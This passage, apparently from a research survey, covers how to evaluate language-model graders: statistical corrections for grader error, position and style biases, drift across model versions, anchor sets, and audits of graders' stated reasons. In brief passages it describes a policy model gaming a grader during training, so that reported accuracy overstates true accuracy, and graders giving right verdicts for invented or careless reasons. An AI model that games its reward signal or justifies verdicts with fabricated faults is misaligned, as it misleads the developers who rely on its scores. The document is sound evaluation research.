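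In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, for any imperfect grader that beats guessing. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a random 10% of the human votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% confidence intervals based on uncorrected grades contained the true win rate anywhere from never to nearly always, depending on the grader and the pair of models. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. PPI++ intervals contained it close to the intended 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide.

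That makes PPI++ the best of the methods tested, but using the graders may not have reduced the number of labels needed. Each pair had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, and the standard formula gives an interval 23 to 26 points wide from those votes alone. Graders of preferences are often this weak. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences on its data.

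### The limit on saved labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ when grades and labels are both pass or fail and the labelled answers are a random sample. They also showed that if the grader's rate of agreement with the true labels on a model's outputs is at least 50% but no higher than the share of those outputs that are truly right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. In that case, the grader can save at most half of the expert labels, however many outputs it grades.

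The reason is that a grader helps by picking out the model's mistakes, and here it makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a grader misjudges 100 of the answers. At best, the grader catches all 100 wrong answers but rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, and it saves 44% of the labels. If it misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, it saves only 20%. If it misses all 100 wrong answers, it has passed everything and saves nothing. The grader agrees with experts on 90% of the answers in all three cases.

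The condition is likely to hold whenever grading an answer takes about as much skill as producing it and the new model is at least as good as the grader. Developers are often in this position with their newest models. A better grader raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four labels instead of two. The running example before gaming is an easy case because the grader misjudges 11% of answers while the model gets 40% wrong, and each label there is worth about two and a half.

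In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far smaller. On MT-Bench, the gain from GPT-4's grades came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain slightly. It was just over two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate. A larger gain is possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is enough data to train a specialised grader.

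Dorner and colleagues also show that uncorrected grades can rank strong models badly. Suppose the grader's own answers serve as the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and every model correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus some that the grader gets wrong. Each extra right answer then counts against the model, so the ranking is exactly reversed. Less extreme errors can still produce a wrong order. With 85% agreement, a model's score can be off by up to 15 points in either direction, so without further assumptions the order is guaranteed only for models more than 30 points apart.

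### Using bounds on the error rates

An evaluator may know only roughly how often a grader errs. If the true-positive rate is between 0.90 and 1 and the false-positive rate is between 0.15 and 0.25, a reported accuracy of 65% means true accuracy is between 53% and 67%. That range is too wide to be much use alone, but the bounds can improve an estimate that also uses expert labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate using constrained maximum likelihood. The method searches for the failure rate and the two grader error rates that make the observed labels and grades most probable, while keeping each error rate within a set range. It assumes that verdicts are pass or fail and that the labelled and unlabelled answers are independent samples from the same model. By default, it calculates the ranges from the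 expert labels, so it doesn't require outside knowledge of the error rates. Each range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true error rate given the labels, and it narrows as labels accumulate.

The bounds reduce variance by ruling out implausible error rates that might fit a small sample, but they also introduce some bias. If an evaluator fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, more data won't remove the resulting bias, so an unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. When failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is a wrong value for how often the grader fails good work.

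Shen and colleagues tested the method on a small model's classifications of toxic comments and on unsafe responses from Alpaca 7B, with Llama models as graders. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with prediction-powered methods, an improvement similar to that from adding roughly 10% more labels. A version that grouped answers by the grader's confidence and set separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe responses. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The theory behind the method covers fixed error rates. The default version instead uses ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate, which the theory doesn't cover, so the evidence for that version is experimental.

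Bounds measured before training would not have revealed the gaming in the running example. With the ranges above, a reported score of 77% implies a true accuracy between 69% and 83%, but the actual accuracy is still 60%.

### Confidence intervals in practice

A confidence interval based only on automated grades can be very narrow and still miss the true value, because it doesn't account for the grader's bias. Gao and colleagues compared machine-translation systems using GEMBA, a language-model grader. The 95% intervals from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while prediction-powered intervals came close to 95%. They recommend having people score both systems on the same inputs. On six datasets, using different inputs for each system increased the variance of prediction-powered comparisons by 11% to 167% on average. They also found that the standard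 significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels, and they suggest a permutation test as a safer choice.

A simpler procedure may capture most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten bins by automated score, had people label the same fraction of each bin, and averaged the labels with each bin weighted by its size. On three human-preference datasets and one question-answering dataset, correcting this average with the automated scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because sorting into bins had already captured most of the information in the scores.

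Using early results to choose what to label next may save more labels, but it can make ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues did this for 19 question-answering systems and pooled all the labels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. Most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes that earlier results don't affect what evaluators choose to label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer variants allow adaptive choices.

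### Error rates measured on other outputs

Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for each model. The Rogan–Gladen correction appears to require less labeling because an evaluator can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the new outputs contain a different share of right answers, while prediction-powered inference does not if its labels come from the old outputs. This result holds only if the grader's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers have not changed.

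In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption by having two graders judge Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Estimate | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
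| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The shared correction used one set of error rates for both models despite this gap, and dividing by a small J magnified the resulting error. Its 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, so the evaluator would have been confident in the wrong winner. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated the lead.

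Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between models. Reports should also state whether scores are corrected, where the labels came from, and which sources of random variation the intervals cover. But these checks can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not clearly distinguishable from zero for either grader, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the grader and 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B, although the models were almost exactly level.

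Theory can bound how far gaming can go, but it cannot supply error rates for outputs that nobody has checked. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes a way to audit automated grades. Its assumptions include representative sampling and stable grader behaviour, and training against a grader undermines both. Measuring the current false-positive rate therefore takes expert labels on the current outputs. In the running example, 100 wrong answers from the newly trained model would be enough to reveal the change, because the grader would accept about 50 of them instead of 20.

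## Repeated and altered gradings: consistency and drift

Expert labels are expensive, but researchers can find some of a grader's faults without them. They can have it grade the same work twice, either unchanged or with a change that should not matter, such as swapping the order of two answers. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. Matching verdicts are only weak evidence of accuracy, since a grader that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would pass any such test.

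### Repeating the same grading

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In their own test, 16 graders judged the same pairs three to five times at temperature 0. Average reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect repetition, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 items with objectively correct answers. The most repeatable grader, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289, third lowest of the 21 graders in the study.

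Swapping the order of the two answers changed more verdicts than simple repetition did. After a swap, the median grader changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's reversal rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. A grader can have a high reversal rate without favouring either position on average. If half of its reversals favour the answer shown first and half favour the answer shown second, its average position bias is zero, although its verdicts on individual pairs still depend on the order.

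### Isolating one bias at a time

In ordinary pairs of answers, length, formatting and quality vary together. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs that differ in as little else as possible and gave them to five graders between April and June 2025:

- For position bias, the two answers were identical.
- For length bias, one answer was a padded version of the other, with more elaboration but no new facts. The averages were 178 and 64 words. Another 25 pairs set a complete answer against a version cut to about 40% of its length, so that the longer one deserved to win.
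- For style bias, one answer was in plain prose and the other had the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The graders saw each pair in both orders.
- For self-preference, two models answered the same question independently.

The right verdict was a tie for all but the shortened answers. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring a feature minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table shows each grader's bias scores for style and length, and its agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs, before and after the most elaborate correction in the main comparison.

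| Grader | Style bias | Length bias | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers, because the graders' preference for markdown would not be a bias if readers simply find it easier to use. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the graders picked it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but one would expect low agreement if the choice hardly matters to people. The bias also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown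 every time in mathematics and had no preference in creative writing.

Style bias does the most harm when it leads a judge to favor a wrong answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test that pairs a wrong answer in professional formatting with a correct one in plain text.

The graders differed in whether they preferred longer or shorter answers, though Claude's preference for shorter ones was a net six pairs out of 50 and may be chance. When the longer answer really was more complete, all five graders recognised this with 88% to 100% accuracy. The same graders showed almost no length bias in Norman and colleagues' test, perhaps because length matters mostly when the answers differ little in other ways.

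Soumik's test used pairs of identical answers, so it probably understates how much order matters when the answers differ, because a grader can notice that identical answers match and declare a tie. Position bias never exceeded 0.04 in that test. On real pairs, Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 12.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would be 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties.

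### Which corrections helped

Soumik compared nine strategies, counting the plain prompt as one. The main analysis covers four corrections:

- grading in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ
- scoring the answers on a five-part rubric
- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- a combination of all three

The rest include majority votes and reference answers. Testing four corrections on five graders gave 20 comparisons, so about one would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no correction worked. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

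On MT-Bench, the combined correction raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both improvements were statistically significant in both of the study's tests. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, but this was significant in only one test. As the third-smallest p-value, it had to fall below 0.0028. It was 0.0009 in a regression and 0.004 in McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where exactly one of the two prompts gave the right verdict. No correction clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

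The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined correction, reached 71.0% agreement at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude. Its lead over Claude and Llama is well within the margin of error. The 71.0% includes ties, which made up 24% of the human verdicts, so it is not comparable with the 85% that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench when Zheng and colleagues left ties out.

Higher agreement did not mean less bias. The combined correction left style bias at 0.74 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised it from 0.68 to 0.73 in Claude. It also turned GPT-4o's slight preference for shorter answers into a preference for longer ones (+0.28). Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered style bias to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 in Claude.

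Some of the gain on MT-Bench probably came from ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie on 4% of pairs with the plain prompt and on 16% with the combined correction, the latter being closer to the human rate. Claude's ties, however, fell from 24% to 12%. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, every tie is a mistake. Grading in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73% to 62% and also significantly lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, the only improvement on LLMBar that remained significant after the correction for multiple tests. An evaluator who wants to check for order effects can still grade in both orders, but turning every disagreement into a tie makes sense only where ties are plausible.

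### Wording and irrelevant material

The wording of a grader's instructions can also change while their meaning stays the same. Soumik cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark of equivalent prompts, on which eight of nine graders always chose the first answer in pairwise tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that an essay's score shifts subtly depending on how the question is posed.

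Adding material to the prompt can distort grades more than rewording the question. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had graders score machine-learning research proposals, some accompanied by a short list of defects. In one condition, the list came from a different proposal but was similar in length, style and tone of authority. This list lowered the scores of sound proposals under every grader, by 0.95 points with Qwen 3.5 and 0.30 with its successor, Qwen 3.6. The graders were partly responding to official-sounding criticism whether or not it applied.

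A grader may also fail to follow its own rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) check for this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* by measuring how much of the overall verdict the rubric can explain. If much of it remains unexplained, something outside the rubric is influencing the result.

### Preference for a model's own outputs

A grader that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or the answers may be good. Soumik's self-preference pairs cannot fully separate bias from quality, because answers that two models write independently can differ in accuracy or completeness.

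*Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert scores to separate favouritism from true differences in quality. Suppose a grader scores its own answers one point above a rival's on average. If experts using the same scale put the gap at 0.6 points, the remaining 0.4 is possible favouritism. Across more than 5,000 answers and nine graders, the study found that some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers too highly by this kind of comparison. They also favoured models from the same family. Repetition and rewording alone cannot establish this bias, because they cannot rule out a true difference in quality.

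Even then, the cause may not be that the grader recognises its own writing. A grader that favours markdown and writes in markdown would show the same pattern. Either way, a benchmark that uses the grader will overrate related models. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found a similar effect in web-search research, where graders significantly favoured rankings produced by language models.

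### When the grading model changes

All of these measurements describe a grader at one moment. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that providers may retire a model or update it without notice, and advises repeating tests of graders periodically. Soumik requested some models by general names that point to the newest version, so the same code could reach a different grader today.

Few studies directly measure how a model's grading changes while its name stays the same. The closest is *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), in which chatbots scored the same items repeatedly over several weeks. Every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. After 25 days, the average difference on presidential actions was 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus. This difference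 includes ordinary run-to-run variation. It is smaller than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated these chatbots from the others on a single day. The chatbots could search the web, so new information or shifting opinion may explain some of the drift. Grading a fixed answer from a fixed prompt should be more stable.

Replacing one named version with the next is easier to study. Zhang and Yang froze the weights of three pairs of successive models and had both models in each pair score the same proposals from the same prompt. They then compared the 30% of proposals that each version scored highest. Two random selections of that size would differ in 70% of their proposals on average.

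| Change of grader | Average shift in scores | Top 30% replaced | Excess over repeating the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average shift in scores is a poor measure of how much the grading changed. Gemma's average barely moved, but Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment to the old scores could reproduce the new ones.

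Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its choice of the top 30% was largely arbitrary. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading its explanations would have had no reason to suspect a problem. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt made its scores vary somewhat more, and it could tell good work from bad on a set of code reviews. A grader that works on one task and prompt therefore needs to be tested again when either changes.

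Newer versions are not reliably more accurate, either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models on judging whether a document answers a search query. With one of the prompts, Gemini Flash's exact agreement with human labels rose from 42.7% in version 2.5 to 48.3% in version 3.6, then fell in versions 3.7 and 3.8.

### Anchor sets

When average scores fall, either the graded system has become worse or the grader has become stricter. The usual way to tell which is to have the evaluator regrade an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs, after every change. Since the outputs stay the same, any change in their scores larger than run-to-run noise must come from the grading model or its prompt.

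Zhang and Yang propose about 200 grading calls on anchors before a new grader scores anything important. The right response depends on what the anchors reveal:

- If most scores have collapsed onto one value, the new grader should not be used.
- If the order of the outputs has changed by more than noise, the evaluator should rescore everything with the new grader or keep the old one.
- If only the general level has moved, the evaluator can adjust the scores.

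They settled the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The anchors indicated that GPT-5.5 was stricter and that an adjustment could address the shift. On the full set, the two versions placed 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off, and adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%. The anchors also underestimated the shift, at 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on the full set, whereas they overestimated the shift for Gemma. Anchors should therefore resemble the work the grader normally grades.

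A hosted model can change at any time, so Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, continuously re-grades 200 anchors, which are items with human labels. The grader scores one anchor after every fifth ordinary item. If its scores averaged 0.05 above the human labels at first and now average 0.12 above them, the grader has changed, whether or not the product has changed too.

Repeatedly checking this gap with an ordinary significance test will eventually produce a false alarm. In Li's simulations, the standard test gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the grader is unchanged. Each bettor starts with 1 unit and gains when the gap moves away from its starting value in a chosen direction. If the claim is true, a bettor's expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100, which triggers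 an alarm, is at most 1%. There are ten bettors, one for each combination of five scores and two directions, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often anyone checks. The observed rate was 3%.

Li tested the method on a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 100 re-gradings. With only 50 anchors and one re-grading every 20 items, it succeeded in 4 of 60 runs for each kind of material. Small shifts are hard to detect with few anchors and infrequent re-grading, but they can matter when two systems have similar scores.

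### When the criteria or the cases change

Drift can also start with people. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) first described how people revise their criteria as they read outputs. For example, someone may realise at the fiftieth answer that invented quotations matter, after marking 49 answers without looking for them. The early and late labels then follow different rules, and a grader that applies the new rule consistently will appear wrong about the early answers.

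Even a small revision to the grader's prompt can change most scores. Li gave one model a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The overall scores of summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 26% stayed the same, though the old and new scores were still strongly correlated (0.84). Such a drop could set off an alarm about the product's quality even though the product had not changed. Li's method allows up to 300 items for the anchors to show whether the grader is responsible. It correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

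Anchors are only a partial solution, because their labels also depend on someone's criteria. When those criteria change, people need to relabel the anchors, or the gap between the grader and the labels will measure distance from an outdated standard. Evaluators should also run the grader on the anchors again after editing a prompt to fix a known mistake. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that such edits can cause errors on cases that the grader used to judge correctly.

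*PromptOps* also describes a kind of drift that a fixed anchor set will miss. The grader and its prompt stay the same, but users start bringing different cases, and the grader agrees with people less often on the new ones. Its scores on the old anchors would not change, so detecting this drift requires new human labels on recent work. The same is true in training, where a rubric can become outdated as the policy learns.

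### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published a three-part method for auditing graders in October 2026. Google advises teams to first grade the same output several times and calculate how much the scores vary, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. The second step is to compare the grader with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The third is to use a separate grader for each criterion and run at least two different models on the same output.

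Comparison with experts is the most important of these checks, because a consistent grader can be wrong and two models can make the same mistake. A second model is more useful for detecting drift. If two graders that used to agree begin to diverge, re-grading anchors with human labels can show whether one of the graders has changed.

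## Audits of the reasons graders give

A grader can pick the better answer and still cite trivial or invented faults. Comparing verdicts won't reveal this, but anyone who revises the work using the grader's feedback will act on those faults.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, give an example. A user asked for advertisements telling people to play a game called Tips in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100, which the experts read as characters. Human experts preferred response B to response A and made four points:

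- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate in advertisements.
- Response A exceeds 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose response B. o3 identified the missing name, the excess length and response B's omission, matching three of the four points. o3-mini matched none. It praised response B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters. o3-mini relied on the heading without counting the characters, so an answer of any length could have earned the same praise with the same heading.

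### Counting the experts' reasons

Wang and colleagues measure how many of the experts' reasons a grader recovers, which they call rationale consistency:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments on a pair of answers into single points, leaving out vague remarks and duplicates. The main test has 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with three to seven points per pair.
2. The grader lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.
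3. Another model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the grader's reasons can match only one expert point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. Vague criticism, such as calling an answer illogical without saying where, scores 0.
4. The researchers add up the match scores, divide by the number of expert points, and average the results over all pairs.

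Experts made three points about one story, for instance, including an objection that a dragon shared its name with a human character. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned the dragon without explaining the problem and missed the other two points. It got 0.25 for the dragon point and 0 for each of the others, so its rationale consistency was 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%.

The best of the 19 models tested scored about 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash similarly trailed Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's points another expert would have listed. The reference lists also combine comments from several people, so a single expert would probably miss some points too.

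The choice of matching model seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1, the scores typically differed by 0.006, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked similarly on 207 pairs of creative-writing samples with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Their experiments don't test for strategic deceit, and o3-mini's reasons look more like carelessness.

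### Training on verdicts and reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained graders with GRPO, using a reward that depends on both the verdict and the reasons:

reward = verdict correctness × rationale quality

The reward scores verdict correctness as 1 or 0. It scores rationale quality by average precision, a measure from search-engine research that gives more credit when reasons matching the experts' points come early in the list. For each matching reason, the researchers calculate the share of reasons up to that point that match. They add these shares and divide by the number of expert points. With four expert points, matches in first and third place give (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. The same matches in fourth and fifth place give (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. Both parts of the reward are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

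The table shows rationale consistency before and after training.

| Grader | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. By DeepSeek-R1's labels, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training with the combined reward reduced that share almost to zero. Rationale consistency improved much less on creative writing, which was outside the training data, so much of what the grader learned may be specific to the kind of comments it was trained on.

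The combined reward also produced more accurate verdicts than verdict-only training. It raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter grader from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. These benchmarks score only the verdict, so the grader could not have gained by imitating the experts' comments. Wang and colleagues then used each version of the grader to train another model. On creative writing in the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, the model trained with the combined-reward grader scored 69.1%, and the model trained with the verdict-only grader scored 62.0%. On hard prompts the difference was two points, within the margin of error.

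*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem by measuring the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive difference between the answers. Training a 14-billion-parameter grader only on verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but that share also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The share fell slightly for an 8-billion-parameter grader, so verdict-only training does not always make reasons worse.

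Lai and colleagues also compared two graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3. Qwen3-14B gave wrong reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B for 59%. When each grader supplied the reward for training a policy, both policies' rewards rose steadily. But on independent benchmarks, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

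Across all the graders that Lai and colleagues used in training, the share of cases with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated at 0.95 with the trained policies' average performance, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.37. However, there were only a few graders, and their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much.

The reference reasons in this study are also questionable, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them and judged whether other graders' reasons matched. It also got the best result of any model. On HelpSteer3, it gave wrong reasons for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts, compared with 11.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. It worked from human comments when writing the HelpSteer3 references. For the other two datasets, the researchers told it which answer had won and asked it to explain why, so those references are themselves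 after-the-fact justifications. People mostly agreed with Gemini's matching in a check of 53 cases, but the check didn't test whether the reference reasons were correct.

### Valid points that experts missed, and invented ones

Both measures compare a grader's reasons with a reference list, so a valid point missing from the list gets no credit. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem because the strongest models' reasons mostly match the references. This agreement is weak reassurance because graders often share errors.

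Rationale consistency also does little to expose invented faults. A grader that finds three of the experts' points and invents two faults gets the same score as one that finds the same three and adds two valid points. In Wang and colleagues' training, an invented fault lowers the reward only if the grader lists it above a reason that matches one of the experts'. Catching invented faults requires checking each claim against the work being graded. DeepSeek has trained a meta-verifier to do this for reviews of mathematical proofs.

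Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, check claims in this way for comparisons of two answers, without a reference list. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to score a grader's reasons on three qualities:

- **Soundness:** the answers contain the evidence cited, and each conclusion follows from the claims before it.
- **Coverage:** the reasons address the important differences between the answers. Another model lists these differences without seeing the grader's reasons.
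- **Decision support:** the claims that pass the checks are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score in one area can't fully compensate for a low score in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give an overall score of 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

Sun and colleagues used these scores to train two small graders, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They then changed an important detail in one answer of each pair and checked whether the grader's reasons changed accordingly. On 1,000 edited pairs, the Llama grader updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training. It repeated a claim that the edit had made false 11.1% of the time, down from 34.0%. DeCert training also made a grader match the experts' points more closely in Wang and colleagues' test, although the training used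 no expert reasons.

Sun and colleagues caution that none of this shows whether the stated reasons caused the verdict. A grader might choose an answer because it is longer and then find a real fault in the shorter one. That fault may be all an author needs to revise a draft, but for a developer using the grader in training, the hidden preference matters more than the stated reasons.

### Reviews of scientific papers

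Checking reasons matters especially in peer review, where authors have to respond to each criticism and conferences have begun to try AI tools. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) points out that two reviews can give similar overall scores but raise entirely different criticisms.

Human reviews are an imperfect standard for judging AI reviews. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted the comments on 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 categories, such as experimental design, notation and data privacy. The average reviewer commented on 5.1 categories, and a paper's reviewers together covered an average of 9.2. An AI reviewer that raises a new point may therefore have found something the humans missed.

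Human reviewers also make mistakes, so Deng and colleagues tried to remove wrong opinions from the reference set. They used language models to split the reviews into single opinions and find disputes, either between reviewers or between a reviewer and the paper's authors. A model then judged who was right using the meta-review, a summary written after the discussion to explain the decision on the paper. Removing the opinions judged wrong, along with duplicates, left 108,600 of the 134,800 opinions.

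The benchmark's completeness score is the number of categories a review covers, as a percentage of the number that all the human reviewers covered. For correctness, GPT-5-Mini rates from 1 to 5 how well the review's comments in each category agree with the remaining human opinions, skipping categories in which no human commented. It also rates thoroughness, or how fully the comments cover the human opinions in a category. The human scores in the table come from comparing one reviewer with the others.

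| Reviewer | Correctness | Thoroughness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.91 | 3.01 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.69 | 2.53 | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.56 | 2.49 | 73.2% |
| Human reviewer | 3.55 | 2.37 | 55.7% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 3.38 | 2.65 | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.30 | 2.14 | 65.5% |

Of the 18 models tested, 14 covered more categories than a human reviewer, but only five had a higher correctness score. Older measures based on shared wording gave misleading results. One of them ranked GPT-5.2 below every other model and several small models above human reviewers.

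The correctness scores also need caution because they measure agreement with human opinions. A model can lose marks for finding a real flaw that all the reviewers missed if they commented on other things in the same category. The grader, GPT-5-Mini, may also have favoured its own model family, since the two highest scores went to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-Mini.

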